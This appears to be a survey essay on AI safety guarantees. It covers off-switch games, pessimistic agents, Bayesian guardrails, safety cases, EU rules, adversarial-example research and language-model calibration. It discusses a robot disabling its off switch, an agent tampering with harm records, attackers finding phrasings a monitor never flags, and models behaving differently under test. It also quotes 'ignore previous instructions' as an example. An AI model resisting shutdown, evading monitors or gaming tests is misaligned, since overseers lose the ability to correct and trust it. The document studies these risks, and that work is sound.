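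Programmers can hard-code the robot to obey shutdown orders. The human in Carey's game can then order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys, for an average payoff of 0.9. But a faulty robot may avoid the situation in which the button works. Giving it a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly. Making it indifferent to shutdown fails if avoiding the button brings even a small benefit. Because Carey objects to relying on the robot's uncertainty, he wants a small, simple shutdown module that still works when the prior or the reward formula is wrong. He would ideally have its code rigorously verified, which requires proof only for this one component.

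*Human Control* (2023) proves that if four conditions hold, robots of this kind shut down when they should. One condition is that the robot knows everything the human has observed. Another is that the human never asks for an unnecessary shutdown, which nervous operators will probably do quite often.

Even a robot with a good prior eventually learns what people want, and then it no longer has a reason to defer to them. Alignment researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. Little is lost if the robot has learned correctly, because it would do what the human wants anyway, but if it has become confident in something false, the human can no longer correct it when correction matters most. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also note that a robot with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it needs from those sources, and only then decide whether to act.

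High stakes make this problem less severe. The robot in the table defers while the chance of a bad outcome, multiplied by the loss, exceeds 1.5. With a loss of 20, it stops deferring when the chance falls below 7.5%. With a loss of 15 million, it keeps deferring until the chance falls below one in ten million. A robot with good estimates would therefore keep deferring about possible catastrophes long after it had stopped deferring about small matters. But it would have to distinguish a risk of one in a million from a risk of one in a hundred million. Showing that its 80% claims are right 80% of the time is far from enough to establish that it can, and checking such small estimates by experiment takes as much testing as checking the failure rates of flight software.

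### Pessimistic agents

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, propose an agent that remains cautious after it has stopped asking for help. It starts with a very large collection of world models and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. At every step it takes the most probable models until together they hold more than a fraction $\beta$ of the probability (for example, 0.95). It then looks for the plan whose worst-case expected reward across those models is highest.

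The agent can also let a mentor, either a human or a program already known to be safe, choose the action. It defers more often when it estimates that the mentor might do much better than the agent's own worst case, and it always defers when every plan has a worst case of zero reward.

Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably never causes an event that has not happened before. Nobody has to describe the event in advance. For any event $E$ that isn't too complex to recognise,

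$$\Pr(\text{the agent causes } E \text{ for the first time}) \le \frac{1-\beta}{w_E}.$$

The number $w_E$ is the prior probability of a world model that matches reality until $E$ happens and then gives zero reward forever. Since $E$ has never happened, this doom model and the true model have made identical predictions, so experience cannot make the doom model less probable relative to the true one. If $\beta$ is high enough, the doom model always stays in the set the agent considers. Any plan that leads to $E$ then has a worst case of zero, and the agent either chooses another plan or asks the mentor.

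The mentor could still cause $E$, so the result protects only against catastrophes that the mentor would avoid. The agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it asks for help falls to zero. The agent can also outperform the mentor: in one example, the mentor flips a fair coin even though heads gives twice the reward of tails, and the agent learns to choose heads more than half the time.

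The required pessimism can be extreme. If $w_E$ is one in a billion, keeping the probability of $E$ below 1% requires $1-\beta$ to be at most one in a hundred billion. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, so that the evidence can raise the probability of the true model and its doomed twins. The theorem also applies equally to harmful and beneficial events, so an agent too pessimistic to cause a new kind of accident would tend to avoid new kinds of success. More immediately, nobody can run this agent unless its collection of world models is very simple, and Cohen and Hutter present it as an ideal for practical systems to approximate.

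### A bound on the risk of each action

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) moves the pessimism from the agent to a guardrail, a separate component that estimates the risk of each proposed action and blocks those above a threshold. The paper compares the problem to consulting a committee of experts whose theories all fit the data. One expert is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote could overrule the expert who correctly predicts a disaster. If the committee instead always adopts the highest risk estimate among its members, it can't underestimate the risk.

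Some theories are too implausible to deserve a veto, so the guardrail drops them. It ranks the theories by posterior probability, meaning their probability given the data. It keeps a theory if that probability is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of the theory itself and all the more probable ones. Call the resulting set $\mathcal{T}_\alpha$. Proposition 4.5 in the paper is that if $\alpha < \delta \cdot P(\tau^*)$, where $P(\tau^*)$ is the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

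$$P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau^*) \;\le\; \max_{\tau \in \mathcal{T}_\alpha} P(\text{harm} \mid x, \tau)$$

at every time and for every proposed action $x$. In other words, the true risk is no higher than the highest risk predicted by any plausible theory. The data don't have to come from a fixed distribution.

Here is an invented case with four theories.

| Theory | Posterior probability | Share of the total down to this row | Predicted chance of harm |
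|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 100% | 0.1% |
| B | 30% | 33% | 1% |
| C | 8% | 8.2% | 20% |
| D | 2% | 2% | 90% |

With $\alpha$ = 5%, the guardrail keeps theories A, B and C and puts the risk at no more than 20%. Averaging the predictions of all four theories by their probabilities gives 3.8%. If the threshold is 10%, the cautious guardrail blocks the action, while one that uses the average allows it. But if the four theories started out equally likely, the guarantee at $\alpha$ = 5% holds with a probability of just under 80%. Raising that probability to 99% requires $\alpha$ below 0.25%, so the guardrail must also keep theory D, and the bound on the risk rises to 90%.

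The guarantee also requires the true theory to have a prior probability above zero. If the developers left that theory out, no value of $\alpha$ works. Even if they included it, they usually don't know what prior they gave it, because they don't know which theory is true. They can work this out in a toy problem with a short list of equally likely theories, but not for a model of the whole world. Bengio and colleagues say it is an open problem whether partial theories could remove the need for one theory that gets everything right.

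They tested the guardrail on a game called an exploding bandit. In each episode, an agent had up to 25 turns to choose among ten options, called arms. Each arm had ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determined which features earned a point. The agent knew the features but had to infer the list from its rewards, which included random noise. If the reward on any turn exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended, so the most rewarding arms were also the most dangerous, much as profit can conflict with safety.

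Over 10,000 episodes with $\alpha$ near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. With $\alpha$ near 1, it rejected few actions and the bandit often exploded. At values in between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories, with more explosions and less reward at some settings, and fewer explosions and more reward at others.

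The result is disappointing for the cautious guardrail, but the game favours averaging. The researchers drew the hidden list from the same distribution that the agent used as its prior, and with only 1,024 possible lists the agent could consider them all. The averaged risk estimate was therefore calibrated by construction. The experiment didn't test a badly chosen prior, where extra caution should matter more. It did show how strict the formal guarantee is. With 1,024 equally likely lists, a 95% guarantee requires $\alpha$ below about 0.00005, which is close to the end of the range where the guardrail rejects nearly everything. The bound held more often than the theory guarantees, although at large $\alpha$ the guardrail usually underestimated the risk of actions that really had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

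Even a guardrail that used the true risks didn't prevent explosions when its threshold was too lenient, because a 10% risk on each of 25 turns gives a 93% chance of an explosion.

Keeping several theories can also help stop an agent from tampering with the system that records harm. While the records are accurate, the theories "harm has occurred" and "the system has recorded harm" fit the data equally well, and a small enough $\alpha$ keeps both in the set. If tampering counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block the agent's first attempt.

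Outside toy problems, exact posteriors require far too much computation, and finding the set of plausible theories is even harder. Bengio and colleagues expect to train neural networks to approximate them. These networks would make errors of their own, which an agent might learn to exploit.

### A predictor with no goals of its own

A risk estimator could also mislead people because it has acquired goals. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) try to show that this is very unlikely for a design called Scientist AI. Bengio is co-president of LawZero, the nonprofit developing it. The researchers worry that language models pick up human drives by imitating human text, and that later training makes this worse by rewarding answers for their effect on the people who rate them.

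A Scientist AI predictor would estimate the probability that a statement is true. Its training data would separate facts from claims, so "The Earth is flat" would appear as "this website stated that the Earth is flat", and the predictor would have to explain why someone said so. It could then answer questions about whether a claim is true instead of predicting what a person would write. Training would never reward or select a predictor for what happens after people use its answers, a condition called consequence-invariance. Other software would use the predictor to choose actions, and a guardrail would withhold any answer that, by the predictor's estimate, would raise the risk of a specified harm by too much.

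The researchers define honesty in terms of calibration. An honest predictor reports roughly the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for its data and prior, whatever the effects of reporting them. It can still be wrong if the data or prior are poor. They show that, with enough computation, the predictor rarely makes confident claims that the ideal Bayesian probabilities don't support. This follows almost directly from their assumption that the predictor converges to the ideal one on the questions it is given in use. The result holds on average, and they acknowledge that the predictor may remain overconfident on some rare questions.

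Their main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor at any given step:

$$P(\text{dangerous predictor}) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}$$

A predictor is dangerous if using it, even behind the guardrail, raises the risk of the specified harm by more than a set limit. If randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how far they are from the ideal one, $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors in any group. For example, if at most one predictor in a trillion is dangerous in every group and training multiplies that share by at most 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a billion.

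The proof takes a few lines of algebra, as Bengio and colleagues say. What matters is whether both numbers are small, and nobody can compute either one directly in practice. Experiments could show that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is too large but could not certify that it is small.

They argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In one example, the predictor guards a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 users over 100 safety-critical turns each. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, only one predictor in $10^{20{,}000}$ makes them all. They stress that this number is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence.

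The example is much less reassuring if the errors aren't independent. One mistaken belief, for instance that flattery never hurts anyone, could cause all 10,000 errors. The share of dangerous predictors might then be closer to 1% than to one in $10^{20{,}000}$. The same problem arises with separately written programs. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a systematic error would have to be rare among predictors with similar accuracy, and that training gives no reason to favour it. That may be true, but it is an empirical claim that the theorem doesn't establish.

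### What the argument leaves out

The theorem covers only the danger that the predictor develops hidden goals. It does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computation, deliberate misuse, hostile inputs, groups of interacting predictors, or the safety of agents built on the predictor. People still have to specify the right harm.

The paper measures danger by the ideal predictor's estimate, which makes its exclusion of honest mistakes broad. If the data would mislead even an ideal predictor about a hazard, a predictor that overlooks the hazard doesn't count as dangerous. The argument also assumes that the guardrail would be adequate if it used the ideal predictor, but many releases that each look acceptable could add up to a serious risk.

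Bengio and colleagues also address the objection that a predictor trained for accuracy might learn to make the world more predictable. They reply that training uses a fixed dataset, so the predictor gains nothing by changing the world. Later observations can be used to train a future predictor, but they never reward the current one. Some predictions affect what they predict, such as a price forecast that moves the market. In those cases, the surrounding software should look for a forecast that stays accurate after its release and, if there are several, can choose the safest.

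Critics could also say that a system may know more than it reports, a problem known as eliciting latent knowledge. Scientist AI would state its reasons in ordinary language and use the probabilities of those reasons to calculate its answer. A false reason should then make its predictions less accurate, which training would penalise. The researchers admit this is only a partial solution, because the network might hold beliefs it can't put into words.

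They answer the complaint that exact Bayesian reasoning is impossible by saying that their accuracy results describe what happens as data and computation grow. In the meantime, they say, developers should leave wide safety margins and let the system abstain when its uncertainty is large. They also reject the worry that a system without goals would be too passive to compete, because separate, auditable code could run searches and use tools for the predictor. They leave the safety of that larger system to future work.

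These replies concern a Scientist AI predictor, which developers would have to build from scratch, though the researchers suggest retraining an existing language model as an experiment. The paper gives requirements for separating facts from claims but no finished method for doing so. The argument therefore applies little to the models now in use, whose calibration is a separate question.

In LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the work, one of the paper's authors calls Scientist AI "the ideal solution for monitoring and guard-railing frontier AI systems". The announcement also states that the safety case rests on assumptions and is not an absolute guarantee. A guardrail for a powerful AI agent may have to judge proposals from a system that is trying to get past it, but the paper leaves hostile inputs to future work. It gives reasons to expect some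 resistance to them, though these reasons are not part of what the theorem proves. For example, the predictor would treat "ignore previous instructions" as something that someone wrote, not as an order.

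## The case that neither property is required

People who reject the claim that safe AI requires calibration and certified robustness make two independent objections. The first is that other evidence can justify deploying a powerful system without them. The second is that they are the wrong target, because a system could have both and still be open to realistic attacks or pursue harmful ends.

### What proofs can reach

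Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool that about a million developers use to test Python programs by searching for inputs that break a property the programmer has stated. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says that he likes formal verification and wants it used alongside other methods, but that many papers claim far too much for it. He objects to three proposals.

One approach is to prove things about a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. He says that even a small model, with a few billion weights, is much too large for verification tools. Researchers can simplify the problem by treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact, but he thinks their conclusions then don't apply to the real system. For instance, in double-precision arithmetic, adding 1 to $10^{16}$ and then subtracting $10^{16}$ gives 0, so a proof that relies on the answer being 1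 doesn't hold for the real machine.

The guarantees in Dalrymple and colleagues' scheme depend on a world model. Hatfield-Dodds replies that this only moves the problem, since someone must still show that the world model matches the world. He would rather researchers spent the time on threat modelling, asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't.

His example is Tegmark and Omohundro's plan for DNA synthesisers that make only sequences with a safety proof. He estimates that proving a sequence safe for humans would take a thousand years of progress in microbiology, as well as quantum chemistry. A synthesiser could much more easily prove that a sequence matches nothing on a list of known pathogens. This would be useful, but it wouldn't stop a terrorist with a new virus, which the plan was meant to do.

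The last proposal is to use AI to write verified software instead of deploying general AI. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports writing such software but doubts it can replace general AI, because explicit code won't beat machine learning at the things machine learning does best, and people will keep using learned systems for those. A user can also easily turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would be best and running that action. Claude's proofs about 123 software libraries show that verified code is getting easier to produce, but they don't resolve the first objection, which is about tasks that nobody knows how to do with explicit code.

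These arguments are strong against relying on proof alone. They don't show that anything else is good enough.

### Layers and alarms

The computer scientist Boaz Barak makes a more positive case in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), on his blog Windows on Theory. He doesn't expect a single insight to solve AI safety. He thinks it will take defence in depth, as in computer security, with work on training, testing and monitoring. He argues that people already rely on corporations and large programs that nobody fully understands, by holding them to specifications, regulations and contracts.

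Barak considers detection more important than prevention. An attacker who is refused help with a weapon can try again and has to succeed only once, but has to escape a monitor's notice every time. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests, independently of one another. Someone who makes 100 attempts has a 99.4% chance of getting at least one answer. But if a monitor flags 5% of harmful requests, the chance of making 100 of them unnoticed is 0.6%.

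The calculation assumes that the monitor's misses are independent, which is as doubtful here as it was for backup software. An attacker who finds a phrasing the monitor never flags can use it 100 times. Detection must also lead to action before the harm occurs, which is easier with a weapons project that takes months than with an AI agent that can do damage in seconds.

A monitor that flags harmful requests doesn't need to be calibrated. If it gives every harmful request a score of 0.3 and every harmless one 0.1, the scores are wrong as probabilities, but a threshold of 0.2 separates the requests perfectly. Operators can find that threshold from past cases. The monitor must still rank requests correctly when conditions change, and operators would need calibrated probabilities to tell whether the remaining risk is below a strict limit.

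Barak asks for a standard of safety at least as high as the advocates of proof do. He notes that about one commercial flight in 16 million has a fatal accident, and wants developers of high-stakes AI to be able to reach any required number of "nines" of reliability. He admits nobody knows how to do this today. Aviation took decades to become so safe, and he doesn't think AI developers have 50 years to do the same.

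### What goes into a safety case

Developers who can't prove that a system is safe still need a way to justify deploying it. Engineers in the nuclear, aviation and defence industries use a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains how this could work for the most capable general-purpose models. The developer has to argue against a starting assumption that the system is unsafe.

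A safety case has four parts. The scope states which system and which use it covers, the objectives define "safe enough", the arguments explain why the system meets the objectives, and the evidence supports the arguments. Buhl and colleagues sketch an example for a model with a trillion parameters that anyone with a free account can use. The objective is to keep the probability that the model causes an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million per year. The argument is that the model couldn't cause such an event even if it tried, because it lacks certain dangerous capabilities. The evidence includes capability tests, reports from outside red-teamers and expert judgements about which capabilities matter. The case allows for a year of better prompting and tools, and for some further training. Beyond that, the developer has to write a new case.

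Ordinary testing couldn't show directly that this objective is met, because by the $3/n$ rule it would take 30 million years of use without a catastrophe. The sketch relies instead on tests of whether the model can do what a catastrophe would require, which is much easier to observe. But the risk estimate then depends on how sure the developer is of the argument. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the testers missed a dangerous capability, the yearly risk of catastrophe if they did miss one must still be below one in ten thousand. Buhl and colleagues don't claim that a case like their sketch would be sufficient, even for near-term systems.

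This "inability" argument stops working once a model has the capabilities in question. A developer must then argue that safeguards would prevent harm (control), that the model reliably behaves well (trustworthiness), or that other AI systems have checked it (deference). In 2024 none of these arguments had well-established methods. Buhl and colleagues list formal proofs as one possible kind of evidence, along with tests, mathematical models and expert judgement, so a safety case doesn't have to include a proof.

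Some safety engineers think that AI researchers have borrowed the name without enough of the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that the usual frontier case treats a model as safe because its developer can't find problems with it at deployment. Aircraft engines, they point out, are safe because of decisions that engineers made throughout development, and testing is only one step. They want a case to cover the system's whole life, from before training until its retirement. It should

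- identify the hazards, with the probability and severity of harm from each;
- explain how the developer removed each hazard or reduced its risk;
- record the risk that remains, and who decided to accept it.

If a model might help someone make a biological weapon, its developers can filter the training data, but some relevant information will get through. They can then train the model to refuse dangerous requests, which also works imperfectly, and add further safeguards against the remaining risk. Feakins and colleagues don't ask for a proof about the network. They expect formal methods to struggle with large networks, since engineers have long questioned how practical these methods are even for more modest software.

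Their criticism makes the required argument more thorough, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence. Their worked example uses placeholders for the effects of the safeguards, such as an "X%" fall in harmful outputs. Critics of safety cases in other industries say they can give false assurance. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on how well safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

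### What laws and companies require

European law requires neither property. *Article 15* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires AI systems classed as high-risk to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, which developers may achieve with backups. The article requires measures against adversarial inputs "where appropriate". Developers must declare how accurate a system is, but the article doesn't mention calibration or proof.

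In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) interpret the Act as allowing some residual risk and not requiring systems to resist every attack. For general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk, Article 55 requires adversarial testing but does not explicitly require the model to be robust. The rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. In June 2026 EU governments approved a delay until 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a press release from the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

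AI companies have mostly relied on safety frameworks, which are company-wide plans for managing the risks of their models. Buhl and colleagues report that by October 2024, 16 companies had promised to publish one and four (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic) had done so. In these frameworks, companies name dangerous capabilities, set thresholds at which they need stronger safeguards, and explain how they will measure the capabilities. Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included safety cases in their frameworks. Feakins and colleagues also compare the companies' risk levels to the safety integrity levels used in other industries, but note that safety integrity levels are usually based on shared industry standards.

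The newest commitments concern oversight. Six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) have agreed with the White House to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They also promised minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The controls are meant to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

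In practice, neither governments nor companies treat calibration or certificates as prerequisites. This is weak evidence that safe AI doesn't need them because, as with the standard for flight software, the authorities may be asking only for what companies can already provide.

### Attackers who ignore the rules

Some of the people who object that certified robustness is the wrong target helped to create the field. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) examined research on defences against small changes to images. Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both this paper and the earlier one with the panda. Most research on these defences assumes that the attacker receives a random image and may change it only by a small amount $\varepsilon$. Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers face this restriction, and compared it with other possible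 restrictions.

| What the attacker may do | Realistic example |
|---|---|
| Make only changes that nobody could notice | None that they found convincing |
| Change anything, if the content survives | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Use any input that looks normal to people | Disguising a face to fool a camera while guards watch |
| Use any input that carries a certain payload | Sending spam or malware |
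| Use any input at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

People watching an illegal stream of a boxing match don't mind if the picture is cropped or has a strange border. Similarly, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. The car's designers have to deal with missing signs anyway, because signs blow over in the wind.

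An attacker may be able to succeed without altering any input, by submitting ordinary ones until the system gets one wrong. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Many of the defences they reviewed increased the network's error rate on ordinary images, which made this attack easier.

They also tested the best defence then known for handwritten digits, which was built to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The defence failed every time against an attack that could change background pixels by any amount but left the digits alone, although people could still read them. Another attack drew a line across the image at a random angle. It required no knowledge of the network and typically succeeded within about six tries.

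Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors on one point, arguing that the number of possible errors matters less for security than whether attackers can easily find and repeat them, and that designers should weigh ordinary accuracy against robustness according to how often they expect an attack. In one comparison, a defence that reduced ordinary accuracy was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

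Gilmer and colleagues make a good case against treating robustness to small input changes as a measure of security, but their paper doesn't justify trusting average performance. They cite an experiment on artificial data in which an adversary could reliably find errors in a network that failed on fewer than one in a hundred million random inputs. If anything, this result supports requiring worst-case guarantees, as long as they cover what attackers really do.

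### Accurate beliefs and harmful goals

Calibration faces a different objection, which is that accurate beliefs don't determine what a system tries to achieve. In decision theory, an agent chooses the action $a$ with the highest expected value,

$$\sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,U(o),$$

where $P(o \mid a)$ is the probability it gives to outcome $o$ if it takes the action, and $U(o)$ is how much it values that outcome. Calibration constrains only $P$. Two systems could both predict correctly that a certain email will persuade 3% of its recipients to hand over their savings. A spam filter uses the prediction to block the email, and a fraudster's agent uses it to choose that email over one that would persuade 1%. Better calibration makes both of them more effective.

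Accurate beliefs can prevent harm. Barak suggests that the Pearl Harbor and 11 September 2001 attacks might not have happened if the attackers had foreseen the consequences better, because the attacks mostly didn't advance their aims. But better foresight prevents harm only when the harm would defeat the attacker's own purpose.

The Off-Switch Game assumes a robot that wants what is best for the human. A robot with some other goal could be perfectly calibrated about what the human wants, correctly predict that the human will switch it off, and disable the switch for that reason.

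The objection is weaker against Bengio and colleagues' guardrail, because its estimates serve the operators' goals even if the agent's goals are bad. An accurate guardrail is more useful when the agent has harmful goals, but such an agent would also work against it.

### Relevance against provability

Advocates of guarantees can reply to Gilmer and colleagues that the guarantees they propose cover far more than small input changes. A safety specification in the scheme of Dalrymple and colleagues describes acceptable outcomes in the world, so it covers a knocked-over stop sign as well as an altered one. But such a guarantee needs a model of the road, and Hatfield-Dodds's objection applies to that model. The properties that are easiest to prove have little bearing on real attacks, while proofs of the most important ones rest on the least certain assumptions. Guarantees will be most useful where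 an important property can be proved with fewer uncertain assumptions, for example in a small program that limits which files an agent can open.

The more general reply is that methods acceptable today may not be acceptable when the stakes are higher. Buhl and colleagues largely agree. They write that nobody yet knows how to assure the safety of systems with much more dangerous capabilities, and that test results will become less informative if systems change their behaviour to pass. They say systems with such capabilities should not be used until developers can make an adequate case for their safety. The argument for proven bounds reaches a similar conclusion, but an adequate case might rest on something other than proof, such as an understanding of the model's internal workings.

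Barak doubts that a safety method will work on future systems if it shows no sign of working now, because he expects those systems to be largely scaled-up versions of current ones. This argument favors layered safeguards, which already work to some degree, over strong guarantees, which nobody has for a large general-purpose model. But partial success against today's users is weak evidence of how the same safeguards would do against a much more capable adversary.

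### The questions that divide the two sides

Most of the remaining disagreement is about facts:

- Does the stated confidence of large language models match how often they are right? A guardrail against catastrophes would need this to hold for very small probabilities.
- Do confidence estimates stay accurate in new conditions, and when an agent or attacker is searching for cases where they are wrong?
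- Can anyone prove a useful property of a network with billions of parameters? If not, would proofs about the smaller programs around it be enough?
- Do the sets of inputs that certificates cover include the requests that real attackers make?
- Can people describe the world, and the harms to avoid, accurately enough for a proof to hold outside the model?
- Can developers bound the rate of very rare failures by testing, even if some systems behave differently under test?
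- How often do layered safeguards fail together? If they rarely do, several imperfect layers could meet a strict limit without a proof, but if one trick defeats most of them, adding more will help little.

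## Are large language models calibrated, and can training make them so?

Whether a large language model is calibrated depends on how researchers measure its confidence. They use at least four methods, and the same model can be well calibrated by one and badly overconfident by another.

The most direct way to measure a language model's confidence is to look at its token probabilities. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. If the text so far is a multiple-choice question followed by "Answer:", the probabilities of A, B, C and D show how confident the model is in each option. Open questions are harder, because the model spreads its probability over many wordings of the same answer. Michael and colleagues point out that written reasoning also causes a problem, because once a model has written "the answer should be C",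 that sentence distorts the probability of the final C.

One can also ask the model to state its confidence as a percentage. This works in any chat window, but the model generates the number as text, like the rest of its answer, and its training may not have connected that number to how often it is right.

Another option is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The disagreement revealed uncertainty that no single reply expressed. The method fails when a model makes the same mistake every time.

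The last approach is to train a probe, a small program that uses the network's internal activity to predict whether the network's answer will be right. Training a probe requires many questions with known answers, and the probe may not work on other kinds of questions.

The right level of confidence also depends on when it is measured. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's confidence before it reasons from its confidence afterward. Suppose a model solves a puzzle on six attempts out of ten. Before it starts an attempt, its confidence should be 60%. Once it has an answer, its confidence should be higher if the reasoning contains evidence that the answer is right, and lower if it contains evidence that the answer is wrong.

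### How overconfidence appeared

Early results were encouraging. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had models estimate, before answering a question, whether they would get it right. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer, 2026) uses the same design and reports that Kadavath's team got better estimates from a probe than from training the model to write them out.

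OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 then showed that post-training can make a model less calibrated. Developers first pretrain a base model to predict text from a huge collection, then post-train it into an assistant, partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. On multiple-choice questions, the base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated, but the version after reinforcement learning was noticeably less so.

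Pretraining favours calibration because it scores the model by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the text that came next, which is a proper scoring rule. Suppose a model gives 90% to one of two continuations in cases where that continuation is right 70% of the time. Its average loss is $-0.7\ln 0.9 - 0.3\ln 0.1 \approx 0.76$. Lowering the probability to 70% would cut the loss to 0.61, so training moves it in that direction. Kalai and colleagues argue more generally that if a model could still reduce its loss by easily scaling its more confident outputs up or down, training hasn't finished. Reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers doesn't push the model toward calibration in this way.

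### Hard questions and easy ones

The models that Michael and colleagues tested were overconfident on average, but not on every task. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from an American law-school entrance test, getting only 58.6% right. On science trivia and on reading questions from a college entrance test, which were easy for them, all but the smallest model were underconfident. Psychologists have known of the same pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect.

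LifeEval tests calibration by telling a model a person's sex and that the person has reached a certain age. The model then guesses the person's age at death and gives the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual age. American life tables supply the true probability for every guess, so difficulty can vary while the task stays the same.

| Guess must be within | Average stated confidence | Average true probability |
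|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

The true probability rises by 82 percentage points between these two rows, but the stated probability rises by only 46. Average overconfidence therefore depends as much on the test as on the model. A developer could reduce it to zero by adding easy questions, but a guardrail would still be overconfident on the difficult cases it has to judge.

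The five models marketed as reasoning models were much better calibrated on LifeEval than the six ordinary chat models, with an average ECE of 0.037 against 0.150. Claude Haiku 3, the worst of the chat models, gave an average confidence of 80% to guesses that had a 53% chance of being right. The reasoning models also tended to be larger, so reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Some models' training data may also have included the life tables.

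### A test of newer models

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested six models, five of them at or near the frontier in mid-2026. Each had to match three short handwritten exam answers about happiness to a 17-year-old man, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man. Random guessing gets a third of the matches right on average. The teenager's answer was the most formal, and the weaker models usually gave it to one of the adults.

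| Model | Correct matches | Average confidence | Correlation of confidence with being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | +0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | +0.02 |

The first two columns of figures are for the basic version of the task, and the correlations combine four versions. For five of the six models, higher confidence was either unrelated to correctness or weakly correlated with wrong answers. GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was almost exactly equal to its accuracy, but its confidence did not indicate which matches were right, like the forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every day. Sending its less confident answers to a human for checking would have caught no more errors than sending answers picked at random.

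Lee herself warns against generalising from these numbers. She used three texts on one topic and had no human comparison group. The set also runs against stereotype by design, so a model that relied on normally useful cues would have been most confident where it was wrong. Ordinary questions probably wouldn't produce such negative correlations. The study does show that a fluent, recent model that was expensive to build can give percentages that mean very little on a particular task.

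It also suggests that the problem isn't permanent. Overconfidence on this task fell from 60 percentage points in OpenAI's GPT-4o to about one in its GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-4o never declined to answer, while GPT-5.6 Sol declined in 15 sessions, sometimes explaining that nobody can reliably infer age or gender from an anonymous text. DeepSeek V4, which is also recent, never declined.

Most chatbot users never see a percentage and judge the chatbot's confidence from its wording. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Staff marked the replies to 22 of the questions by hand, partly on whether they communicated uncertainty and stayed consistent. Many answers were accurate, but the chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current, and several gave rules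 that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied in all of it. Leaving out such caveats is also a form of overconfidence, but ECE does not measure it.

### "Calibrated language models must hallucinate"

A theorem by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), shows that keeping the base model's good calibration is not enough to prevent hallucinations. In this literature, a hallucination is a plausible falsehood that a model presents as fact.

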